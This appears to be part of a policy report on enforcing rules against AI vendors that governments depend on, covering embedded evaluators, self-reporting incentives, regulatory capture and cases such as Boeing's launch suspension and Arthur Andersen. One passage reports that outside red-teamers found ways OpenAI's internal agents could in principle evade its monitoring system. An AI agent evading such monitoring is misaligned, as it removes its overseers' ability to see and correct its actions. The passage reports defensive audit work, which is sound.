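Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that let Apollo tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo and Transluce may also explain how redactions affected their conclusions. So even when OpenAI withholds a piece of evidence, it cannot easily hide that something important is missing.

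The rule on unreleased models leaves a larger gap. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine at least one unreleased OpenAI model but cannot publish anything about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a government that wanted them would have to ask OpenAI.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak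 to staff OpenAI has not already approved.

An earlier exercise shows how useful deep access can be. From 21 July to 11 August, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair could read OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found several ways agents could in principle have avoided the monitoring, and some agent activity it did not cover. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it has in use, but that METR has not checked the fixes.

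Because of these gaps, a vendor may fail to report a violation it never noticed, so an honest vendor with poor monitoring can look as clean as one with no violations. This does not mean that any agent exploited the gaps. Two outsiders found them in only three weeks, something no buyer could have done by testing the product.

### What Gujarat learned about auditors

Independent evaluators are useful only if they report honestly on the company that gives them access. The best evidence on how to encourage honest reporting comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where the same four economists also tested extra pollution inspections. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

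*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and kept 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers then visited some of the plants unannounced to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

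Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change cannot have come only from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

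The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants cut it most, probably because Gujarat's regulator punished extreme violators hardest. The experiment changed several features of auditing together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

| Feature in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
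| Random assignment | A public body draws an evaluator from an approved list | Vendors choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Fixed fee from a common pool | Vendors pay into a fund that they do not control | No common fund; METR relies on donations, and Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats some tests on a saved copy of the model | The second team would need the vendor's permission |
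| Reports to the regulator | The enforcer receives the full findings | The public receives a redacted version |

METR and Transluce avoid the worst of the payment problem in Gujarat, where polluting plants paid their auditors, because neither would lose a fee by criticising OpenAI. They could still lose access. Transluce, for example, hopes to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI. A vendor that controls future access has some of the influence over its evaluators that the plants had over their auditors, even if it pays them nothing.

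Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

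Random assignment would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If a lottery chose among only four or five of them, each vendor would soon know them well. Back-checks would also take more preparation. An engineer can recheck a chimney a week later, but a second AI tester can repeat a test only if the vendor has kept the same version of the model, its instructions and the surrounding software.

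More truthful audits could partly offset the way dependence weakens a threat. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance that the government would carry out a $400 million exclusion was too low to deter a $50 million gain. If audits raised the chance of detection from 50% to above 62.5%, the same threat would deter the vendor. But if the vendor saw only a one-in-ten chance that the government would carry out the exclusion, even perfect audits would fail to deter it, because the expected cost could not exceed $40 million.

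### Getting vendors to report themselves

Several rules, including California's, New York's and GSA's, require AI vendors to report certain incidents or violations themselves. As *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains, a firm that reports a violation gives up its chance of getting away with it, so a firm that cares only about money will stay silent if the penalty is the same either way.

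The answer is a lower penalty for violations that firms disclose. Let R be the penalty for a violation the vendor reports, and S the penalty for one the enforcer discovers. If the enforcer is equally likely to carry out either penalty, the vendor reports when

R < p × S

In the earlier example, a vendor that hid its violation faced a possible $150 million fine, which cost it $60 million on average. Reporting the violation would double that average to $120 million without a discount, because the vendor would give up its 50% chance of escaping detection. If the enforcer cuts the fine for reported violations to $74 million, reporting the violation costs $59.2 million on average, slightly less than hiding it, so the vendor reports it.

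This discount barely weakens deterrence. A vendor deciding whether to skip $50 million of required tests still expects to lose more than it would save, whether it plans to report the violation or hide it. The enforcer also saves the cost of investigating vendors that confess. The economist Robert Innes later added that early disclosure lets someone repair the harm sooner. For example, an agency that learns its chatbot is leaking data can switch off the feature that day.

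The right discount depends on how likely each vendor is to get caught, which the enforcer rarely knows. A vendor that controls nearly all the evidence might put its chance of detection at 0.1. It would then expect to pay only $12 million if it stayed silent, and it would report only if the fine were below $15 million. If the enforcer offers every vendor a fine of $14 million for reported violations, this vendor comes forward. But the same offer makes violations profitable for the vendor that used to run its tests, which can now skip them, report itself and expect to pay $11.2 million while saving $50 million.

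A government could instead raise the penalty for concealment and leave the fine for a reported violation at $150 million. To persuade the secretive vendor to report, the penalty for a hidden violation would have to exceed $1.5 billion. The European maximum of 3% of turnover reaches that level only for a company with annual revenue above $50 billion, and New York's $3 million is far below it. Better detection would allow a smaller gap between the two penalties. If evaluators raised the secretive vendor's chance of getting caught to 0.9, a discount of just over 10% for reporting would be enough.

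Some current rules give vendors little reason to report their own violations. Under the Energy Department's clause, a vendor that waits for the agency to find a violation still gets a chance to fix it before paying any penalty.

A vendor can also avoid reporting violations by not looking for them. The law professor Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that making companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring employees, because what the companies find may be used to punish them. The same could happen with AI agents, since a vendor that records everything its agents do will have more incidents to report than one that records little. Rules on self-reporting therefore need a separate duty to monitor, and someone with enough access to check it, as the METR and Redwood evaluators did at OpenAI.

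If the government needs a vendor's model too much to punish the vendor, the vendor's main reason to hide a violation may be to avoid publicity. A smaller fine for self-reporting will not persuade it to come forward, because it never expected to pay a fine. Confidential reporting would remove the fear of publicity, but it would also prevent other vendors from learning from the case, and the paper-mill study suggests that most of a penalty's value comes from its effect on firms that see another firm pay it.

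Competition authorities often spare the first member of a cartel to confess, which makes silence riskier because another member may confess first. Even when a vendor acts alone, a company that builds the vendor's model into a product may hold some of the same logs. If an enforcer reduced the penalty only for whichever of the two reported first, each would have reason to fear that the other would report.

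## Regulatory capture and how it differs from dependence

Evidence of a violation is of little use if the official who receives it is unwilling to act. One reason may be dependence, where the official fears losing the vendor's product. Another is regulatory capture, where the industry has steered its regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. The two look alike from outside, because in both cases a vendor breaks a rule and nothing happens. A second supplier can free an agency from dependence, but it will not change the mind of an official who sides with the vendor.

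### From Stigler to a stricter test

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, contains the best-known statement of capture theory: "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries want things only a state can give, such as a bar on new competitors, and politicians provide them in return for votes and money. Each member of the public loses so little from this exchange that hardly anyone fights it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

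Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled the bargain in more detail in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out a firm's true costs. When the agency succeeds, the firm can pay it to keep quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting or by reducing what the firm gains from the agency's silence.

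Suppose disclosing a failed safety test would cost a vendor $50 million. The vendor cannot safely give an official cash, so it hints at a future job, and each dollar it spends this way is worth only ten cents to the official. The vendor would spend up to $50 million to keep the test hidden, so its offer could be worth $5 million to the official, and no civil service pays a bonus that large for reporting a failed test. Severe penalties make the problem worse. If the failed test could lead to an exclusion that costs the vendor $400 million, its offer could be worth $40 million to the official.

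Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. Broadly, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Narrowly, it is only the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them.

The broad sense makes capture too easy to find, because almost every rule benefits somebody. Stigler told researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference. In an 1892 letter they discuss, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the industry's federal regulator, because the regulator would come to take the railroads' view. The letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture, though scholars have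 cited it as evidence of capture itself.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Describe the public interest precisely enough that someone could show the description to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

They accept that this high bar may miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are far more common. They also expect most capture to be weak, meaning it reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. Only strong capture serves the public so badly that abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely would be better.

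GSA's AI clause shows how hard this test is to meet. GSA softened the clause's terms on bias and liability after industry objected, but Tillipman considered the original bias requirement unworkable, so softening it may have served the public too. The cap on liability is more suspect, although some smaller vendors might not have bid without one. Nobody can show that this was capture until someone sets out what the public needed from the clause.

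### Influence without bribes

An industry can win officials over without offering them anything. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in his chapter about the 2008 financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's book. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official who regards a vendor's researchers as the leading experts on a risk may accept their opinion on whether a violation matters.

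In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that officials and public interest groups cannot get through it. A vendor can take advantage of information dependence by withholding its test logs, but it may escape scrutiny just as well by sending the regulator 10,000 pages of them.

Officials may also hope to work for the industry later. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why this "revolving door" is harder to police than bribery. A bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. But an official who has watched lenient colleagues move into good industry jobs can conclude, without any agreement, that leniency helps in getting one.

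### The Australian nursing home inspectors

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) tested some of these ideas on Australian nursing home inspectors. It compared the inspectors' attitudes with their past jobs, their hopes of future jobs and how strictly they enforced the standards.

Capture turned out to be three separate attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with particular homes' problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. But past jobs did not predict the other two attitudes, which were more common among inspectors who hoped to move into an industry job.

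Neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules. An official's sympathy for a vendor, or a former job there, is therefore weak evidence of lax enforcement. However, tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so an agency's enforcement can weaken even if none of its staff change their views.

Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's career, and that restricting moves to and from industry is a flawed remedy. In AI, such restrictions would also keep out many of the few people who know how to test a frontier model. But the prospect of an industry job may influence AI regulators more than it did the nursing home inspectors they studied, because AI companies can pay far more than nursing homes.

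### Evidence on AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences US AI policy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals and too little on others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | What it involves |
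|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying for or against particular policies |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious companies |
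| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

These counts show which channels the experts noticed, and those may not be the most effective. For example, a lobbying meeting is easier to spot than an official's admiration for a company.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines news articles published around large international AI events for evidence of influence. It found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can reveal what companies tried, but it seldom shows whether a rule would have been different without their efforts.

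*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little evidence that public comments alone allow information capture.

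This is only a partial test of Wagner's theory. It compares comments of equal length, so it leaves out their volume, which was central to Wagner's concern. Companies can also save their best evidence for private meetings. A comment can attract attention without having any effect. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

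These studies document attempts at influence and experts' fears about it, but they do not show that AI vendors moved a particular rule away from the public interest. Other groups also have a motive to influence regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, health care and education among the interests that AI could threaten. A regulator that is harsh on AI vendors may therefore have been captured by another interest group.

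### Telling capture from dependence

Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured agency as one that gives some weight, α, to the firm's interests and the remaining weight, 1 − α, to the public's. Combining this with the earlier condition for an enforcer, and ignoring legal costs, the enforcer punishes if

(1 − α) × (B − L) > α × S

where B is the value of future compliance, L is the enforcer's loss of service and S is the cost of the penalty to the vendor. Dependence raises L, while capture raises α. In the earlier example, exclusion would cost the vendor $400 million and bring the government $100 million of future compliance.

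| Enforcer | α | Loss of service (L) | Weighted public gain | Weighted loss to vendor | Excludes the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 0 | $300m | −$200m | $0 | No |
| Dependent, but with a second model running | 0 | $60m | $40m | $0 | Yes |
| Captured, but not dependent | 0.3 | $0 | $70m | $120m | No |
| Slightly captured, with a second model running | 0.1 | $60m | $36m | $40m | No |

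In the last row, a little capture is enough to waste the money spent on a second model. Excluding the vendor would hurt it ten times as much as it would benefit the public, so an official who gives the vendor's interests only a tenth as much weight as the public's will still refuse to exclude it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows capture without much sign of dependence. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) recounts that an FAA inspector apparently warned of cracks in Southwest Airlines' planes as early as 2003. Nothing happened, because a more senior inspector was close to the airline's management. FAA staff let Southwest fly problematic aircraft and even warned it about upcoming inspections. In 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, which it could presumably have imposed years earlier.

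The reviewers who approved Microsoft's GCC High despite their doubts seem to have been dependent rather than captured, since they cited the disruption refusal would cause. The Pentagon in 2026 was a clearer case, since it openly set out to punish Anthropic while its commanders still relied on Claude.

The most informative test would be how an enforcer behaves after a replacement for the vendor becomes available. An enforcer that held back only because of dependence should then start to punish violations, and it should have been strict all along with vendors it did not need. Small fines are a less reliable test because they interrupt no service but also cost the vendor little, so a captured enforcer might impose them too. In the example, the official with an α of 0.3 would refuse to exclude the vendor but would still impose a $150 million fine if the fine brought the same future compliance.

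Internal records can help distinguish capture from dependence. A dependent agency's files might show that staff investigated a breach and recommended a penalty, but their superiors rejected it because of the disruption it would cause. A captured agency might never open an investigation. But a captured official can also use disruption as an excuse, so someone with no ties to the vendor should check the estimate of what switching would cost. An official who keeps finding reasons not to buy a replacement may also be protecting the vendor.

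Leniency alone does not prove capture or dependence. The FAA lets airlines report many safety problems without facing sanctions. This can look like capture, but the scheme produced about 900,000 reports, and the Government Accountability Office found that such data were unavailable any other way. Reiss argues that capture and useful collaboration differ in degree or in outcome.

Ayres and Braithwaite also think some capture is good for society. An agency that cares about a firm's costs may stop insisting on literal compliance when the firm already achieves the rule's purpose. For example, a tester might accept a vendor's own safety test if it works as well as the official one. This sympathy becomes harmful when the agency stops responding to firms that cheat.

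### How dependence can turn into capture

An agency that relies on a vendor talks to it often, and many of those conversations are about keeping the service running. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate, such as frequent contact between the same few people, also make capture and corruption easier. Agencies often rotate their staff to prevent this, but then lose the trust and knowledge that cooperation requires. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials who work on AI will keep meeting the same companies whatever their agencies do.

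Relying on a vendor for evidence is also risky. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) argues that sophisticated interest groups can exploit policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data and cooperation.

The US Minerals Management Service depended on industry in a different way. Companies paid it royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, and its sales of that oil and gas became a substantial source of government revenue. Investigators found that staff had accepted meals, drinks and lodging from the industry, and the Interior Department's inspector general described a "culture of ethical failure", as Reiss recounts. The need for revenue put officials and oil companies into business together, though it did not make anyone accept gifts.

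By Carpenter and Moss's definition, dependence becomes capture when the vendor deliberately uses it to steer policy. Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella showed in *Capture by Threat* (2003) that interest groups can control officials with threats as well as bribes. For example, a vendor might threaten to withdraw its model if an agency insists on audits. If the agency drops the audits before the vendor has said anything, the result is the same, but the cause is dependence alone.

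Microsoft's free security upgrade of 2021 falls between these cases. Proving capture would require evidence that Microsoft wanted to weaken security rules. The company denies that it meant to lock agencies in, and even if it did, that would only show that it wanted to sell more software.

### Governments that coerce vendors

Stigler also called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry" (quoted in *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*). A government that buys from a vendor can use the threat of exclusion to obtain things that no rule requires, such as public support, silence or a product that favours the ruling party. The law professor Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can profit in a similar way by threatening an industry with a harmful law and accepting favours for not passing it.

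Carpenter and Moss's approach can be adapted to test a vendor's claim that a government used a penalty to coerce it. The vendor should be able to name the standard of behaviour that applied, and show that the penalty served some other purpose and that officials intended this. Its case would be strong if it had broken no written rule, if rivals had done the same thing without punishment, or if the government had acted only after the vendor criticised it.

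American law has a similar test. In 1996 the Supreme Court considered the case of a rubbish haulier who lost a county contract after criticising county officials. It ruled that the constitution protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech, unless the government can prove that it would have ended the contract anyway. Courts considered retaliation again when Anthropic challenged its treatment by the government in 2026.

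Dependence protects a vendor from coercion as well as from deserved punishment. If an agency buys a second model so that it can punish violations, it can also more easily drop a vendor whose executives have annoyed a minister. A government that makes its threats more credible therefore needs written standards and someone outside the agency who can check that officials follow them.

### Tripartism

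Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism as a remedy for capture, in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party to enforcement. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations with the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector and receive the inspection report, and could go to court if the inspector ignored a dangerous machine.

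When activist groups can also sue, capture becomes more expensive because the firm has to win over each group as well as the regulator, and some activists cannot be bought. Suppose a firm would save $5 million by breaking a rule and could win over the regulator for $2 million, making capture profitable. If two groups could also sue and each cost another $2 million to win over, the total would rise to $6 million, which is more than the firm would save.

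Firms may still capture a group's leaders. Ayres and Braithwaite propose telling members what their leaders agreed to, so that rivals inside or outside the group can compete to replace them. But *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that the reforms they propose are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

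Another objection is that activists may prefer a fight to a solution. Scholz studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also argue that excluding activist groups encourages zealotry. A group that cannot see the evidence cannot tell a cooperative firm from a cheat, so it has reason to attack both. They accept, however, that legal rights alone will not be enough for a group that lacks money and expertise.

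The need for expertise would be a serious obstacle for campaign groups working on AI, and so would secrecy. A government could hardly tell such a group everything it knows about a model that runs on a classified network. Many groups would also need funding that does not come from AI companies, which is why Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more limited arrangement in which working groups of government evaluators, academics and nonprofit experts would receive developers' reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures. Developers' staff could take turns serving, but would have to step aside where they had a conflict of interest. Outsiders would gain information and a part in the response, but no right to sue.

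A right to sue would also affect agencies that are dependent but not captured. A campaign group does not use the agency's model, so it could demand a penalty that the agency would never impose. That would make the threat of a penalty more credible. But if the group won an order excluding the vendor, the agency's staff and the people they serve would bear the disruption. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting groups sue for fines and disclosure while leaving the government to decide whether to exclude a vendor.

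## What governments did when a supplier they needed broke the rules

The US government has a standard procedure for barring contractors that break the rules, and it has had to decide many times whether to use that procedure on a supplier it needed. Those suppliers mostly sold rockets, audits and office software, but officials faced the same choice they would face with an AI vendor. They could tolerate the violation or lose something that was hard to get elsewhere.

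### Suspension and debarment

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*, agencies may award contracts to "responsible contractors only". An agency that doubts a contractor's integrity can suspend or debar it. Suspension is temporary, used during an investigation or court case, and requires only "adequate evidence". Debarment generally lasts up to three years and requires a conviction, a civil judgment or proof that the misconduct more likely happened than not. Both normally stop every federal agency from giving the contractor new business.

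The official must judge the contractor's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust it now. The rules forbid officials to exclude a company to punish it. A contractor that cheated two years ago can therefore stay eligible by showing that it has repaid the money, dismissed the people involved and tightened its controls.

This protects the government from a company that would cheat again, but it does little to deter the first offence. A vendor that saved $50 million by skipping required tests, then spent $10 million on reforms that satisfied the official, would still be $40 million ahead. Any punishment has to come from elsewhere. The Department of Defense (2011) told Congress in a report on contracting fraud that only the Justice Department can hold contractors civilly and criminally accountable for fraud.

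Officials also do not have to exclude a contractor when they have grounds to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. Some statutes, however, exclude offenders as a punishment. These exclusions are often mandatory, and the buying agency generally cannot waive them.

An excluded contractor usually keeps the work it already has. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.405-1 Continuation of current contracts* lets agencies continue existing contracts unless the agency head decides otherwise. An agency with two years left on a contract could therefore keep using a debarred vendor's model until the contract ended. To extend the contract or add new work, the agency head would have to give "compelling reasons" in writing.

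The Defense Department's supplement to the regulation has long given examples of such reasons, including that only the excluded contractor can provide what the department needs and that the need is urgent. The rules therefore let officials waive the penalty because the department depends on the contractor. But the official has to write the reason down, which leaves better evidence than a decision never to start proceedings.

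### Fraud by large and small defence contractors

If dependence protects suppliers, the Pentagon's most important contractors should suffer less for fraud than its minor ones. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) tested this by measuring how military contractors' share prices moved when the press reported that they faced a fraud investigation, an indictment or a suspension.

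This method, an event study, compares a share's actual return with the return it would normally have earned, given what the market did. Suppose a contractor's shares usually move in line with the market. On the day of the report the market rises 1% and the shares fall 3%, so the "abnormal return" is −4%. If the company was worth $2 billion, investors in effect expect the news to cost it $80 million in fines, legal fees, lost contracts and other losses. Any one company's shares might have fallen that day for another reason, so researchers average the abnormal returns over many reports.

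The average abnormal return was negative, so investors expected fraud to cost contractors money. But firms among the 100 largest defence contractors lost significantly less than the others. The difference remained after Karpoff and colleagues controlled for the firms' overall size and other factors. Size matters because a $10 million fine is a smaller share of a large company's value, whoever its customers are.

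By the time a newspaper reports an indictment, the government has already detected the offence. In the compliance condition, p × q × S ≥ G, the fall in the share price therefore roughly measures q × S, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its cost to the firm. Investors expected this product to be lower for the Pentagon's main suppliers.

Ranking in the top 100 is a crude measure of dependence, though. A company can make the list by selling fuel that a dozen rivals could deliver, while a small firm outside it may be the only maker of a particular valve. Large contractors also have more lobbyists and employ voters in more congressional districts, and the study treats rank as a sign of influence. Its result therefore fits regulatory capture about as well as it fits dependence. To distinguish between the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare firms that have a rival for the same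 product with firms that have none.

Counts of exclusions support the same conclusion. *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined the 43 largest contractors of 1999, which received over 45% of that year's contract dollars. The government had suspended or debarred only one of them, for five days. From 2013 to 2017, the Pentagon gave more than $334 billion in contracts to firms with fraud on their records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Contracting Fraud* (2019). The Pentagon's own report on those years named nine firms it had suspended or debarred.

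The $334 billion probably exaggerates the leniency, since it would include all of a conglomerate's contracts even if the company had settled only one small case. Excluding a giant company over a fraud in one office would also often be too harsh. The Department of Defense told Congress that when allegations look serious, its buyers will probably plan to get the goods from other sources, but they can do that only where other sources exist.

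### Boeing's rocket units, 2003 to 2005

In 1998 Boeing beat Lockheed Martin to most of the launches in the Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle rocket programme. The U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* reported in July 2003 that Boeing had thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. The Air Force suspended three Boeing units and three former employees from new government contracts, and worded the order so that Boeing could not escape it by reorganising. The rest of Boeing, including its military aircraft business, could still sell to the government.

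Boeing and Lockheed were the programme's only two suppliers. The Air Force's decisions closely followed what Lockheed was able to launch.

| Launches | Could Lockheed do them? | What the Air Force did |
|---|---|---|
| Two from California in 2004, already Boeing's | Not in time | Left them with Boeing |
| Seven between 2005 and 2009, already Boeing's | Yes | Moved them to Lockheed |
| Three of the four in the next batch | Yes | Disqualified Boeing and chose Lockheed |
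| The fourth, a spy satellite due up in 2005 | Not in time | Waived the suspension and chose Boeing |

Spaceflight Now's *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* reports the two launches that Boeing kept. In *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II*, the U.S. Air Force justified the waiver for the spy satellite, a "compelling need exception", on the ground that only Boeing could do the job at the time. It had already waived the suspension once, in August, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003).

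When the Air Force announced the suspension, it also said it would help pay for a $220 million Lockheed launch pad on the West Coast. The pad would not be ready for the 2005 satellite, but it would give the Air Force a choice of supplier for later launches there, making it less dependent on the company it was punishing.

Punishing Boeing also strengthened Lockheed. Lockheed gained ten launches whose prices had not been set (Satellite Today's *Boeing Acts Fast To Repair Damage* (2003)), so it could negotiate knowing that its only rival could not compete. In December the Air Force bought a launch from Lockheed without competition because Boeing was ineligible (U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003)).

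Officials had expected the suspension to last two or three months, but it lasted 20. One reason may be a second scandal, which broke in November 2003, over Boeing's recruitment of an Air Force official who had handled its contracts. The Air Force lifted the suspension in March 2005. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* cited changes in Boeing's management and culture, and $1.9 million that Boeing had paid towards the cost of reviewing the matter. Air Force Magazine's *Aerospace World* (2005) noted that the Air Force could suspend the Boeing units again if the company was indicted or convicted.

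The acting Air Force secretary, Peter Teets, gave another reason for lifting the ban when he called it "imperative that we have two proven launch systems", according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. The article adds that planning for the next competition, for 18 to 24 launches, could then resume. Boeing may have earned its return by reforming, but the Air Force also needed it back in time to bid against Lockheed.

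In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle the government's claims over both scandals. At the end of that year Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their government launch businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, so the Air Force still had two kinds of rocket but their makers no longer competed.

Boeing's case is the best example here of a government carrying out a costly threat against a supplier it needed. The Air Force could do so because it divided the penalty, excluding particular Boeing units from particular launches and making exceptions only where it had no substitute. An agency could treat an AI vendor similarly by moving its routine drafting to another model while keeping a benefits system on the vendor's model. But the Air Force could plan launches years ahead, whereas the use of an AI model can spread through an office between one contract and the next.

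### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

The American government depends on accounting firms more as a regulator than as a customer. Federal law requires every company listed on a US stock exchange to have an outside auditor, and only a handful of firms can audit a multinational. If one of those firms disappears, the companies it audited still have to find another auditor.

There were five such firms until 2002. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against two of them within three and a half years, with very different results.

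| | Arthur Andersen, 2002 | KPMG, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Staff shredded documents about their client Enron as regulators began to investigate | Partners sold tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax |
| Alternatives | Four other large firms | Three other large firms |
| Imposed | Indictment, conviction and a $500,000 fine; suspension from federal contracts | $456 million, an outside monitor and limits on its tax work |
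| Waived | Nothing | Prosecution, as long as KPMG kept to the agreement |

The fine on Andersen was trivial, but the indictment destroyed the firm. Clients had started to leave when the Enron scandal broke, and many more left after the indictment. A firm with a criminal conviction could not audit listed companies, so Andersen gave up that business in August 2002. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury about what counted as a crime, but by then it was too late to save the firm.

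Prosecutors announced the KPMG agreement three months later. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent employees and even the national economy. KPMG kept to its terms, and a court dismissed the charge in January 2007.

If KPMG had closed, three firms would have remained, but some companies would have had fewer than three possible auditors, because an accounting firm may not audit a company to which it also sells certain kinds of consulting. Suppose KPMG audits a bank that buys such consulting from two of the other three firms. If KPMG closes, the bank has one possible auditor left, and that firm can charge what it likes. If Andersen were still in business, the bank would have two. The penalty on Andersen had therefore made the same penalty on KPMG much more disruptive.

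But the two firms also behaved differently. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to cooperate, whereas Andersen refused to plead guilty and went to trial. Regulators had also penalised Andersen only a year earlier over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. Prosecutors might therefore have treated KPMG more leniently even if they had not cared about the audit market. Still, concern about the market very likely played some part, since the attorney general himself mentioned the economy.

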